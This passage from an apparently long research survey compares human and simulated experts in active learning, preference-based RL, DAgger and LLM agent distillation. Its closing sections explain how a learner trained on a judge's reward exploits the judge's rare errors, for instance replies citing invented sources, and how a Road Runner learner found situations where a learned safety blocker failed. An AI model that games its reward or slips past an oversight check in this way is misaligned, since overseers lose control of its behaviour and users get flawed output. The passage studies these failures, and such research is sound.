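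Hakimi and colleagues collected all the labels in advance and revealed each one when the learner queried it. Their crowdworkers therefore never faced a batch made up of the learner's hardest cases, and could not adjust their judgement from round to round as annotators in a live project might.

#### Confident errors and border control

Classifiers trained on model labels made a larger share of their errors with high confidence than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2–14% of a classifier's errors had confidence above 0.90, depending on the encoder. The share was 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with Qwen3.5's. The comparison used 3,800 human labels and 24,774 model labels, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference. Inconsistency among the crowdworkers may also explain some of it, because conflicting labels on similar comments make a classifier less confident.

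Whatever the cause, a moderation team that sends only low-confidence verdicts to human reviewers would catch fewer of these errors, and uncertainty sampling would miss them for the same reason.

Some errors also clustered by topic. People labeled 33% of 51 comments about border control as hostile, while GPT-5.2 labeled 82% as hostile with two questions and 78% with one. Qwen3.5 labeled 88% as hostile with its reasoning mode on and 96% with it off. With the single question, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged several comments, including a rhetorical question about who had caused the events of 2015 and a remark that the border had been protected before.

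The guidelines count calls for stricter borders as negative portrayal, so the models may partly have been applying the guidelines more literally than people did. The human labels are also a weak standard here, because pairs of crowdworkers agreed only 61% of the time on the 13 border comments in the evaluation set.

The classifiers trained on simulated labels learned the same tendency. Comments about the border made up a share of their false alarms four to five times as large as their share of the test set, compared with 2.4 times for classifiers trained on human labels. But the test set contained only about 11 such comments, and removing them changed macro-F1 by at most 0.004, so a team that looked only at the overall score would not have noticed the problem.

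Comparing the shares of comments that the model and people flag is no more reliable. On 38 comments about Islam, GPT-5.2 with two questions labeled 63% hostile and people labeled 66% hostile, but they agreed on only half of the comments.

All these figures treat the crowd's majority as correct, which puts any other source of labels at a disadvantage. An independent expert relabelled 120 of the evaluation comments and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them, but with Qwen3.5 on only 75.8%. In 26 of the 29 disagreements with Qwen3.5, the model had flagged a comment that the expert had not. The expert agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the comments where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% of those where it was split, so the majority is least dependable as a standard on ambiguous comments.

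### Parity with stored labels

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Next Generation Active Learning* results comparable to human annotation with no annotators in the loop. In their system, five language models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, label every item. A small program trained on 50 labelled examples then combines their answers, taking into account each model's confidence and consistency.

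The "human" labels in this comparison are the ones that come with four public datasets of news articles, film reviews, questions and medical abstracts. Qi and colleagues do not describe recruiting annotators for the study, so the experiment cannot show how people would have labeled the items that the learner chose. It shows parity with a scripted expert that returns the datasets' own labels, and the final test is scored against those datasets' labels too.

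The result is still useful evidence about robustness to wrong labels. The combined labels matched the stored ones on 95% of film reviews, 89% of news articles, 80% of questions and 78% of medical abstracts. Even with more than a fifth of the medical abstracts labeled wrongly, the classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on the stored labels.

Two corrections during training helped the learner. The system halves the weight of any label that conflicts with the learner's prediction, and it trains the learner to avoid classes to which all five models assign very low probability. On film reviews, the learner did better than it did with the stored labels, which Qi and colleagues attribute to these corrections. The two conditions therefore differ in training procedure as well as in the source of the labels.

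The corrections also miss mistakes that the learner and the language models share, because the two agree and the wrong label keeps its full weight. The system also needs more stored labels than the 50 examples, because Qi and colleagues checked the combining program on labelled validation sets of 452 to 29,672 items.

### Preferences about a walking robot

In preference-based training, an expert chooses between pairs of behaviours, and these choices train a reward model that scores the learner. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared people with a scripted expert as the source of these choices.

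The learner controlled a simulated two-legged robot that had to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, the researchers chose 200 pairs of short clips on which several reward models disagreed, so this was also a form of active learning. Fifty people judged each pair, with the option to call the clips equal or say they could not tell, and the majority decided the label. More than 2,000 people took part. The scripted expert chose the clip with the higher total of the task's built-in reward.

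The table gives each learner's reward as a fraction of what a learner trained directly on the built-in reward obtained over the same period. The first column comes from a separate comparison in which people and the script labelled the same clips. After that, each learner produced its own clips.

| Task | After one round, same clips (people / script) | Before the last round (people / script) | After the last round (people / script) |
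|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

People did better than the script when both labelled the same early clips. The two did about equally well for most of training, and the script did better at the end. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that people could no longer guide the learner well once its behaviour came close to the target, because the clips had become hard to tell apart.

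Their data on agreement don't fit this explanation well. If the clips had become harder to distinguish, the 50 judges should have agreed less, but kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Agreement was especially high for standing, where the final gap between people and script was widest. Metcalf and colleagues themselves note that the rise suggests the choice became easier.

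Another possibility is that people increasingly agreed on a standard that differed from the built-in reward.

#### Why the script has an advantage

The same built-in reward produced both the script's answers and the test scores. Suppose that this reward counts only speed and posture, but people also care whether a gait looks natural. Given a clip of a fast, jerky walk and one of a slightly slower, smooth walk, the script chooses the jerky walk and people choose the smooth one. A learner that follows people's preferences perfectly will then score lower than one that follows the script.

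The script's disagreement with the standard (δ in the previous section) is zero by construction, so every difference between the people's standard and the built-in reward counts as human error. This makes the people's early lead more impressive and their late deficit harder to interpret. New judges could resolve this by comparing the finished behaviours without knowing whether people or the script had trained them. They might not favour the learner that people had trained, because its "walk" sometimes had both feet off the ground, as in a run.

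The early lead is probably related to ties. In the first round, people often called two clips equal, but the script never did because the clips' total rewards always differed at least slightly. When a robot is flailing at random in both clips, a tiny difference in reward gives little information about how to walk, and a firm preference can mislead the reward model.

Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest annotator agreement and on 100 random pairs. The random pairs gave better results for standing (0.66 against 0.55) and walking (0.87 against 0.56), and slightly worse results for running. A team that keeps only the labels on which its annotators agree may therefore discard useful examples.

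#### Scripts with human-like flaws

Lee and colleagues had already tried to make scripted teachers more realistic. Their benchmark, *B-Pref*, contains a perfect teacher and five with one flaw each:

- The noisy teacher chooses at random, with odds that depend on the difference in reward.
- The mistaken teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time.
- The skipping teacher declines to answer if neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour.
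- The tying teacher calls clips equal if their rewards are close.
- The short-sighted teacher gives more weight to the end of each clip.

If clips A and B have total rewards R_A and R_B, the noisy teacher prefers A with probability

P(A) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B))

where β sets how reliable the teacher is. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as β grows the teacher approaches the perfect one. With β = 1, the value used in the benchmark, a lead of 1 point in reward gives the better clip a 73% chance and a lead of 5 points gives it more than 99%. Most errors therefore fall on pairs that are nearly equal, where they matter least. The mistaken teacher is as likely to get an obvious pair wrong as a close one.

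Both learning algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often did poorly with these two teachers. Random errors average out only with enough labels, and preference experiments use few. The tying and skipping teachers trained better learners than the perfect teacher did on a difficult task, getting a four-legged robot to walk. This agrees with what Metcalf and colleagues later saw with real people in the first round.

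All six simulated teachers still base their labels on the true reward, so none of them reflects a preference that the reward leaves out, or a misunderstanding of the task that a group of people might share. A method that copes with all five flaws can handle careless teachers, but it may still fail with people who consistently apply a different standard.

### Rehearsing the training of chat models

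*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al., 2023) was an early attempt to simulate human feedback for chat models, as *B-Pref* had done for robots. Its models are now old, but the study is still useful because it ran whole training methods with both simulated and human feedback.

Each run began with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10,000 demonstrations. The model wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and an annotator chose the better answer in each pair. Several methods then used these choices to improve the model. Annotators compared the resulting model's answers on 805 new instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The model's win rate was the share of these comparisons it won. In one version of the experiment, simulated annotators made both the training choices and the final comparisons, and in the other, crowdworkers made both.

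#### Why the simulator needed noise

Dubois and colleagues first tried a single GPT-4 prompt, which was far too consistent to match human annotators. One annotation differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time for people and 10% of the time for the prompt.

Switching to the mix of 13 simulated annotators raised the rate to 0.26. Reversing a quarter of the choices at random raised it to 0.43 and accounted for most of the gain in realism. If the reversals are independent of everything else, they lower agreement with the human majority from 65% to about 58%.

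The noise mattered because it made the reward model imperfect in a realistic way, and over-optimisation then appeared as it does with human feedback.

The GPT-4 prompt was also a poor guide to which method works best with people. In the experiment that used the prompt, generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward was clearly the best method. In the experiment with people, this method had a win rate of 50.7%, compared with 55.1% for PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

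#### How well the rankings carried over

Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the simulated and human results, where 1 means an identical order. This figure includes models they did not train, such as GPT-4 at the top and an untuned model at the bottom, which almost any judge would rank correctly. For the six models they trained themselves, the correlation was 0.94, which amounts to two adjacent models swapping places. The simulator rated a version trained on more demonstrations above the starting model, while people rated it below.

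The simulation reproduced the order of the methods more reliably than the size of the differences between them. People slightly preferred the PPO model to ChatGPT (55.1% against 52.9%), while the simulated annotators strongly preferred ChatGPT (61.4% against 46.8%). People did not evaluate two methods that did badly in simulation, so the study cannot show whether they would also have rated those methods poorly.

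Dubois and colleagues then asked people to judge models that had trained entirely on simulated feedback.

| Model | Win rate with human judges |
|---|---|
| PPO, trained on human choices | 55% |
| PPO, trained on choices from the single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| PPO, trained on choices from the noisy simulator | 43% |

The simulator that was best for comparing methods produced a model no better than the starting model. The consistent GPT-4 prompt, which had been misleading for such comparisons, gave about half the improvement that human feedback did.

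### What each measure can show

Agreement is the easiest of the three measures to obtain, but a single average can be misleading. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs of answers for which people had a clear favourite. The weaker model picked the same answer as people on 57% of coding pairs, little better than chance, and the stronger one did so on 88% of mathematics pairs. The result also depends on which pairs the test includes. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that reward models do markedly worse when the better story was written by a person and the worse one by a language model, a bias that would not show up in a test made up only of model-written stories.

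The treatment of ties can also affect how similar human and simulated preferences appear. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), language models and non-expert annotators compared a chat model before and after training. The majority of the language models preferred the trained version in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. The majority of the annotators preferred the trained version in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest equal. The two groups differed mainly in how readily they called a tie. With ties left out, the trained version won 83% of the language models' decisions and 85% of the annotators'.

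Even an accurate agreement rate does not determine how well the learner will do, because it counts random errors and near-ties the same as systematic errors like those on border control.

The training method also affects how well simulated labels work. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) took a public set of human preferences and replaced the labels with those of a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people then compared the resulting chat models on 250 pairs of answers. The probe's labels gave better results than the original human labels when the training method was IPO, but worse results when it was DPO, though still better than random labels. The study attributes the difference to DPO's greater sensitivity to label errors. With so few judges and pairs, the direction of these results is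 more reliable than their size.

If people label the test set, downstream performance comes closest to what a product team needs to know, but common cases dominate the score. The 51 comments on border control with both human and model labels showed a gap of 49 percentage points, which barely showed in the results on a test of about 1,000 mixed comments. A company worried about hateful threats would learn more from a few dozen human-labelled threats and harmless look-alikes than from thousands of ordinary conversations.

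Muslimani and Taylor (2025), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 45 studies of preference learning and found that fewer than half had tested their methods on people other than their own authors. Muslimani and Taylor's method pre-trains the reward model on examples of poor behaviour, all labelled with the lowest possible reward, before any teacher answers a question. It beat an established algorithm with scripted teachers, and again with 16 human participants on two simple balancing tasks. This is good evidence that the ranking of these two methods carries over to people on easy tasks, but it doesn't show whether people would have given the same individual answers as the script.

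None of these experiments tested novel cases. Hakimi and colleagues drew their training and test comments from the same accounts and the same period, and Qi and colleagues used the standard splits of existing datasets. Testing a simulated expert on a kind of item absent from its training data would require withholding that kind on purpose, or waiting for a new kind to appear and asking people to label it.

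## Experiments with human and programmed experts in DAgger

Labelling a comment is much the same task whoever wrote it. The task in DAgger is less natural, because the expert must give the right action, moment by moment, in a situation that the learner has created and may still control. A program can do this as easily as it answers any other query. People find it much harder, and most researchers who work with human experts have changed the method.

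### The experts in the first DAgger paper

Ross and colleagues used a person as the expert in only one of their three experiments.

| Task | Expert | Result with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a kart | A person with a joystick | No falls off the track after 15 rounds |
| Playing *Super Mario Bros.* | A planner with the game's full internal state | About 3,000 of 4,200 to 4,300 units of distance per stage |
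| Reading handwritten words | The letters stored with the dataset | 85.5% of letters right, against 83.6% with cloning |

In the handwriting task, the learner reads a word letter by letter and uses its previous guess as a clue. Cloning always gives it the correct previous letter during training, whereas DAgger gives it its own previous guess, even when that guess is wrong.

No task had both a human and a programmed expert, so the results can't be used to compare the two. The kart experiment shows that DAgger can work with a human expert under easy conditions, with one person supplying only a steering value on one track. The learner set its steering five times a second, so the 1,000 images in a round cover a little over three minutes of driving. At that rate, the Mario planner's 100,000 labels would have taken a person more than five hours.

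After the first round, the learner alone drove the kart, and the expert's steering values served only as labels. Later researchers identified this arrangement as the main difficulty for human experts.

### Naming the right action without control

A planner computes its action from the current state, whether or not the action is carried out, but a human driver turns the wheel a little, watches the car respond and adjusts. DAgger disrupts this feedback. If β, the expert's share of control, is zero, the driver's steering has no effect on the car. If β is between zero and one, control switches between the driver and the learner.

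In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue that people experience this switching as lag in the controls and change how they steer to compensate. They cite aviation research in which pilots who sense that they have lost some control of an aircraft tend to overcorrect, sometimes until it oscillates. Labels collected this way would record how someone drives a car that only partly responds to their steering, and the learner would copy that behavior.

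The person can instead label a recording after the learner finishes. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* with ten students who knew robotics but not the algorithms. They compared ordinary demonstration ("human-centric" sampling) with labelling what the robot did, as in DAgger ("robot-centric" sampling). The task was to use a robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm clear of three others.

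Each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts in two rounds of 20. Half the students did the labelling first. To label an attempt, they watched it at half speed and used a mouse to indicate how the arm should have moved. Each method thus trained on 60 runs per student. The robots trained on demonstrations alone succeeded in about 60% of tests, and those trained with DAgger in about 40%.

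Five of the students then drove the arm through five runs each and tried to reproduce their own commands in the labelling interface. The correlation between their original commands and their labels was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. By the measure used earlier for stand-ins, the students' labels often disagreed with their own commands.

Poor labels may be only part of the explanation. The robot's mistakes left it in positions that required backing up or sharp changes of direction, which are harder to learn than a clean push. On held-out runs, the DAgger-trained networks' predictions differed from the students' labels by 3.4 mm on average, compared with 2.1 mm for the other networks. Laskey and colleagues suggest that the complexity of the corrections may be responsible, but inconsistent labels would also produce a larger error, and the experiment doesn't distinguish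 between the two explanations.

The same paper also compared the two methods in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with a perfect programmed supervisor. DAgger outperformed learning from demonstrations when the learner was a simple linear model, but when it was a deep decision tree, both methods reached the supervisor's level at the same rate. Random errors in the labels slowed both methods about equally. Like the deep decision tree, the robot's neural network was a flexible learner, so a team that had tested only in the grid worlds would probably have expected the two methods to perform equally on the robot and missed the gap of 20 percentage points.

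### Letting the person take over

Kelly and colleagues' remedy, human-gated DAgger, replaces the coin toss over who acts with the person's judgement:

1. The learner drives while the expert watches.
2. When the expert thinks the car is getting into danger, they take the wheel and have sole control until they hand it back.
3. Only the actions from these stretches become new labels.
4. The learner retrains on all the data so far, and the next round begins.

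The expert is always driving normally when the labels are recorded, and the labels still begin in situations that the learner got into. They cover fewer situations than DAgger's labels do, because a mistake that the expert doesn't notice or considers harmless produces no label.

Kelly and colleagues compared human-gated DAgger with DAgger and cloning on a two-lane road with a parked car roughly every 30 metres. Every learner started from the same 10,000 human labels and then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, as the person's share of control shrank. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag had begun to degrade the labels, but they didn't measure label quality.

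Kelly and colleagues also trained learners on a real car, with simulated obstacles. In about a kilometre of test driving, the behavioral cloning learner had one collision and left the road six times. The DAgger learner had one collision and left the road once. The human-gated learner had no collisions and never left the road, although Kelly and colleagues caution that this is too little driving to draw firm conclusions.

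A takeover also records when a person became worried, which ordinary action labels do not. The learner in these experiments was a group of neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues measured its doubt by how much the networks' outputs differed. They set a threshold at the average doubt during the last quarter of takeovers. When the finished learner started from situations above this threshold, it collided 12 times as often and left the road 20 times as often as when it started from situations below it.

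#### Saving the expert's time

Human-gated DAgger requires someone to watch the learner constantly. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) tried to call the expert only when needed. Some earlier methods, such as Ensemble-DAgger, compare the learner's action with the expert's and hand over control when they differ too much. This reduces the number of training labels but saves little of the expert's time, because the comparison requires an expert action at every step.

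Their method, RND-DAgger, detects unfamiliar situations instead. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each situation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers on the training data, so its predictions are worse in unfamiliar situations. When the prediction error passes a threshold, the expert takes over and keeps control until the error has stayed low for a set number of steps.

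Biré and colleagues first ran the comparison with programmed experts on a racing game, a maze and a simulated running robot. In the maze, RND-DAgger reached the goal 72% of the time, compared with 63% for Ensemble-DAgger and 45% for plain DAgger. On the race track, the three methods' results were within about one percentage point of one another, but RND-DAgger called the expert 368 times and Ensemble-DAgger 2,785 times. The programmed expert played for the equivalent of 28 minutes on the track with RND-DAgger and 52 with Ensemble-DAgger, and for 27 and 86 minutes in the maze.

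A human then served as the expert on the race track. Supplying actions while the learner was driving felt so unnatural that the experiment compared RND-DAgger only with human-gated DAgger. The two reached similar success rates from similar numbers of demonstrations. RND-DAgger took much less of the person's time, because the game could run at high speed until the learner needed help.

The comparison with programmed experts included several methods that were hardly usable with a person. One of them, Ensemble-DAgger, had the highest average score on the race track by a very small margin, but it needs an action from the expert at every step. RND-DAgger also has a practical weakness, because the expert must be ready to take control at once. That is reasonable in a game that can pause, but it could be dangerous in a moving car.

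#### Human corrections on current robots

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose reward model to decide when a robot needs help. The model uses the camera images and the instruction to estimate how much of the task is complete. The robot hands over to a person if estimated progress drops sharply, as when the robot lets go of an object, or if progress stalls for a longer period, as when the robot repeatedly misses a grasp. The person then controls the robot for the rest of the attempt.

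In simulation, a trained robot policy served as the expert. The researchers limited these experiments to four tasks on which this policy could reliably recover from the learner's common failures. On a real robot arm, the expert was a person using remote control. The table gives the robot's success rate without expert help, both before training and after two rounds of corrections. ThriftyDAgger switches to the expert in novel or risky states, and Diff-DAgger does so when the policy is uncertain.

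| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack two blocks | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread from toaster to bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Take two objects out of a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so a difference of ten percentage points is only two attempts. The steady improvement on all four tasks is better evidence than the lead over any one competing method. It shows that human corrections still help robots that start from a large pretrained model.

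The reward model determines only when the person is asked for a correction, so a false alarm wastes some of the person's time but does not add a wrong action to the data. If a failure is missed, no correction is collected for it. The method also responds only after progress has stopped, which can take several seconds. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık note that this makes it unsuitable where failures are dangerous or hard to undo.

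### What programmed experts establish

An experiment with a programmed expert that is equally reliable everywhere can show how useful the learner's situations are as training data. This is harder to show with people if they label those situations badly. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* provides the clearest comparison. A robot arm has to push neighbouring objects aside until it can grasp a target, and the arm blocks the camera's view while it works. The teacher is a program that knows where all eleven objects are.

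The researchers trained students on equal numbers of the same teacher's labels and changed only where the labels came from.

| Source of the situations | Labels | Success on 511 test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own runs | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| The student's runs | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| The teacher's own runs | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Both, after three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Labeling situations from the student's own runs added about 21 percentage points, more than the gain from quadrupling the number of labels on the teacher's runs. Most of DAgger's benefit came in its first round, and the next two rounds added about two points each.

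This result is compatible with Laskey and colleagues' finding that labels on the robot's own attempts made things worse, although the two seem to conflict. The tasks and the amounts of data are very different, and the states a learner visits can be very valuable for training it even if people label them too poorly for it to benefit. The program also gave richer labels than a person could, since each was a full set of probabilities over 16 possible movements.

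Researchers can therefore use a programmed expert to establish how well a method works when label quality is not a problem, but they need to test the method with people to learn how much of that benefit remains.

### Experts with hidden information

The teacher in the retrieval study had information that its student lacked. Suppose an object has slipped to the left behind the arm in one run and to the right in another. The camera shows the same picture both times, but the teacher recommends different pushes. If nothing else available to the student distinguishes the two runs, more labels will not help, as in the earlier example of the goal at one end of a row.

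Earlier information can often distinguish them. For example, an object that was about to slip left when the arm covered it has probably gone left. The student in this study had a memory of earlier observations, and its success rate fell from 90.7% to 85.8% without it. The student also received a plan, which the teacher computed from a complete view of the scene before the first push. Following the plan without adjusting it worked in only 43.4% of scenes, because the objects were not exactly where the plan assumed. The plan was useful because it told the student what to expect, and the student could correct that expectation whenever it saw an object.

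The teacher, which had full information throughout, succeeded in 96.7% of the simulated scenes, six percentage points more than the student. In 40 trials each on a real arm, the teacher succeeded in 95% and the student in 90%. The teacher had to pull the arm out of the way about 17 times per trial to see the whole scene, and it took 193 seconds on average, compared with 67 for the student.

A teacher that already has the location of everything gains no information by looking, so its labels can't show a student when looking is worthwhile. As a next step, the researchers suggest a student that can detect when its plan has become useless and choose to look again.

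Human experts can also use information that the learner lacks. Kelly and colleagues point out that their driver had many such sources of information. The learner received only a handful of numbers, such as its speed and its distance to the next car in each lane. If a person slows down for something that those numbers leave out, the learner can't reproduce the label from its inputs, just as it can't when a planner uses hidden information. Designers can list exactly what information a program has access to and remove some of it, which they can't do with a driver.

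### Language models as students and teachers

Recent work applies DAgger to language models that use tools to carry out long tasks. In the studies below, the expert is always another model. A human expert would have to read thousands of unfinished attempts to fix software and write the next command for each.

Constant switching of control is less of a problem for language models than for drivers, because a language model reads the whole history of a task before each turn and has no physical feedback to lose. In their work on software repair, Li and colleagues could therefore use DAgger's original method of choosing at random who acts. They trained on 2,338 repair tasks and tested on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

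| Training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Copying the teacher's own successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Teacher supervision on the student's runs only | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Student begins, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Student and teacher alternate at random (DAgger) | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The third method, on-policy distillation, starts slowly because a weak student's early attempts soon fail, leaving the teacher to advise on hopeless situations. After about 3,000 training samples, the smaller DAgger student solved 20% of a 100-task subset, while the distilled student solved 13%. Students trained to copy the teacher's runs have trouble later in training instead. In the situations that it reached by itself, such a student at first became more like the teacher and then less like it, which did not happen with the DAgger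 student.

Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, switch control from the student to the teacher only once. The student begins a repair task, and the teacher takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and completes it. The teacher gets the history so far, with no hint that another model produced it. Only the teacher's turns become training data.

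They tried this with two pairs of models. A 7-billion-parameter student learned from a 32-billion-parameter model specialised in software repair, and a 32-billion-parameter student learned from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller student improved from 13.3% to 17% on SWE-bench Lite, another set of tasks from the same benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, further training on 3,000 complete runs by the teacher raised the larger student from 31.2% to 36.0%. A mixture of 961 complete runs and 961 takeovers raised it to 39.0%, and adding more complete runs to the mixture brought it to 40.0%. The mixture also did better than takeovers alone, so takeovers worked best as a supplement to complete runs.

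### Checking the teacher by results

DAgger treats the teacher's answer as correct in every situation, including those the teacher would never have reached itself. The results of Lauffer and colleagues suggest that these answers can be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was set to take over from the larger student on 2,308 tasks, all chosen because a language model had solved them before, but only 62.3% of the runs ended in a working repair. Some of the failures were probably bad luck, and in some the student may have finished before the teacher took over. Even so, training on every run would have included a good deal of advice that didn't lead to a working repair.

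In software repair, the program's tests show whether a repair works, and Lauffer and colleagues kept only the runs that passed all of them. This check is difficult in plain DAgger because the tests cover only the actions that were carried out, and many of the teacher's labels are suggestions that never were. Letting the teacher finish the task produces a result to test, but it may also make the student worse. Li and colleagues' students did 2.5 to 2.8 points worse when the teacher finished the run than when the two models alternated.

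Some runs that passed the tests still contained long loops in which a model read the same file again and again. Lauffer and colleagues removed any run with three identical actions in a row or 20 consecutive file-reading commands. Such runs made up 8.5% of the smaller student's training data. Without this extra filter, the smaller student scored 11%, worse than before training, and the larger one lost 3.6 points. The larger student also lost nearly all its improvement when its own turns stayed in the training data alongside the teacher's.

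Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*, check individual pieces of advice more directly. The student attempts the whole task. If its answer is wrong, the teacher finds the earliest mistake and rewrites that one step, and the student continues from there. If the student goes wrong again, the teacher corrects the next mistake, up to five attempts. The run becomes training data only if the student eventually succeeds.

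The student does most of each task itself, so its success is fairly good evidence that the teacher's corrections helped, though it can also succeed despite a useless correction. A later reinforcement learning stage starts just before the original mistake and rewards any route to the right answer, so the student can improve on the teacher's correction. With both stages, a 7-billion-parameter student came close to the performance of its 72-billion-parameter teacher across 12 benchmarks.

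Filtering by results also changes which tasks the student learns from. When Lauffer and colleagues added 2,476 harder tasks, only 12% of the runs passed the tests, and the filter discarded the rest. Lyu and colleagues exclude from supervised training any task that remains unsolved after five corrections, and bring back a small share of these tasks for reinforcement learning. Such filters remove much of a teacher's bad advice, but they leave the student with few examples of the tasks on which the teacher is weakest.

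## Experiments in which a learner is trained against a model of the human

In most of the experiments described so far, the learner copied an expert's answers. In another common setup, the learner produces its own answers and receives a reward based on scores from a stand-in for the human, usually called a judge or reward model. The stand-in's mistakes do more harm here than in imitation, because training pushes the learner towards whatever the judge wrongly approves.

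### Why reward makes rare mistakes common

Suppose a company uses a judge to score its assistant's replies. One reply in 1,000 cites an invented source, and the judge, which cannot look up sources, scores these replies above all others. A classifier trained to copy the judge's scores would be badly wrong on about one reply in 1,000.

Suppose the assistant writes several replies to each question and sends only the highest-scoring one. With 100 replies per question, the chance that at least one contains an invented source, and therefore scores highest, is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. With 1,000 replies it is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%.

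Reinforcement learning reaches the same result more gradually. When the assistant writes a reply with an invented source, the judge's high score makes similar replies more likely, and those are rewarded in turn. The judge still scores 99.9% of the assistant's original replies correctly, but the assistant no longer writes replies like those.

Mistakes in the other direction usually do less damage. If the judge rejects one kind of good reply, the learner stops writing it and can often find another. In the earlier active learning example, selecting difficult conversations raised the stand-in's error rate from about 2% to 16%. Training on reward can raise it much further, because it selects for the errors themselves.

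### A stand-in for a human safety supervisor

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, provided an early and clear case. They wanted a learner to master a video game without ever taking an action that a human supervisor considered disastrous. They used three Atari games and defined one kind of disaster for each:

- in *Pong*, moving the paddle into a zone at the bottom of the screen
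- in *Space Invaders*, shooting one's own defensive barriers
- in *Road Runner*, losing a life on the first level

In an experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched a slowed-down game for the first 4.5 hours, blocked every disastrous action and substituted a safe one. A neural network, the blocker, then learned from these decisions which actions to stop. It replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. Saunders and colleagues set the blocker's threshold to reduce the chance of letting a disastrous action through, even if that meant blocking some safe ones.

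The learner's reward still came mainly from the game, with a penalty for each blocked action. But if the blocker let through a disastrous action that earned points, the reward encouraged the learner to repeat it, much as a judge's wrong approval would.

Learners caused more than 10,000 disasters in each game without oversight. With the blocker, they caused none in *Pong* or *Space Invaders* and still learned to play well. In *Road Runner*, the blocker reduced deaths from about 50 per 10,000 frames to 1.

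With an earlier version of the *Road Runner* blocker, deaths were rare at first, but after 16 million frames the rate climbed almost to the level without oversight. By trial and error, the learner had found situations unlike the blocker's training examples, in which the blocker failed to block fatal actions that also earned high reward. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 human labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. A small number of wrong labels had made the problem much worse, and a test early in training would have given little warning of it.

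The games differed mainly in how hard the disaster was to recognise. In *Pong*, it depends on the position of the paddle, and 120 examples were enough to train the blocker. That blocker also stopped every disaster when Saunders and colleagues applied it to a learner that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A stand-in can therefore remain reliable against a learner that seeks out its mistakes, if the concept is simple enough that the stand-in has learned it for every situation the learner can reach. Disasters in *Road Runner* were more varied.

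#### The cost of rare disasters

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much of a person's time such a blocker requires:

time = seconds per frame × frames per disaster × disasters needed for training

In *Pong*, collecting 120 examples of attempted disasters took about four and a half hours of watching (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per example × 120 examples). The time was short because an untrained learner attempts a disaster every 166 frames. Once it has learned to avoid them, it attempts one in about 100,000 frames, and collecting 120 examples would take 110 days.

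A rare case may require only a few examples, but the time needed to find them grows in proportion to its rarity. Saunders and colleagues suggested deliberately looking for disasters, for example with a learner that explores aggressively. They also suggested bringing the person back for more supervision as the learner's behaviour changes.

### A large reward model in the role of the human

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips, rather than on yes-or-no decisions like those used to train the blocker. The learner could then practise for many hours while people judged less than 1% of its behaviour.

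Measuring over-optimisation with real people is expensive because every stage of training requires many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by simulating the people.

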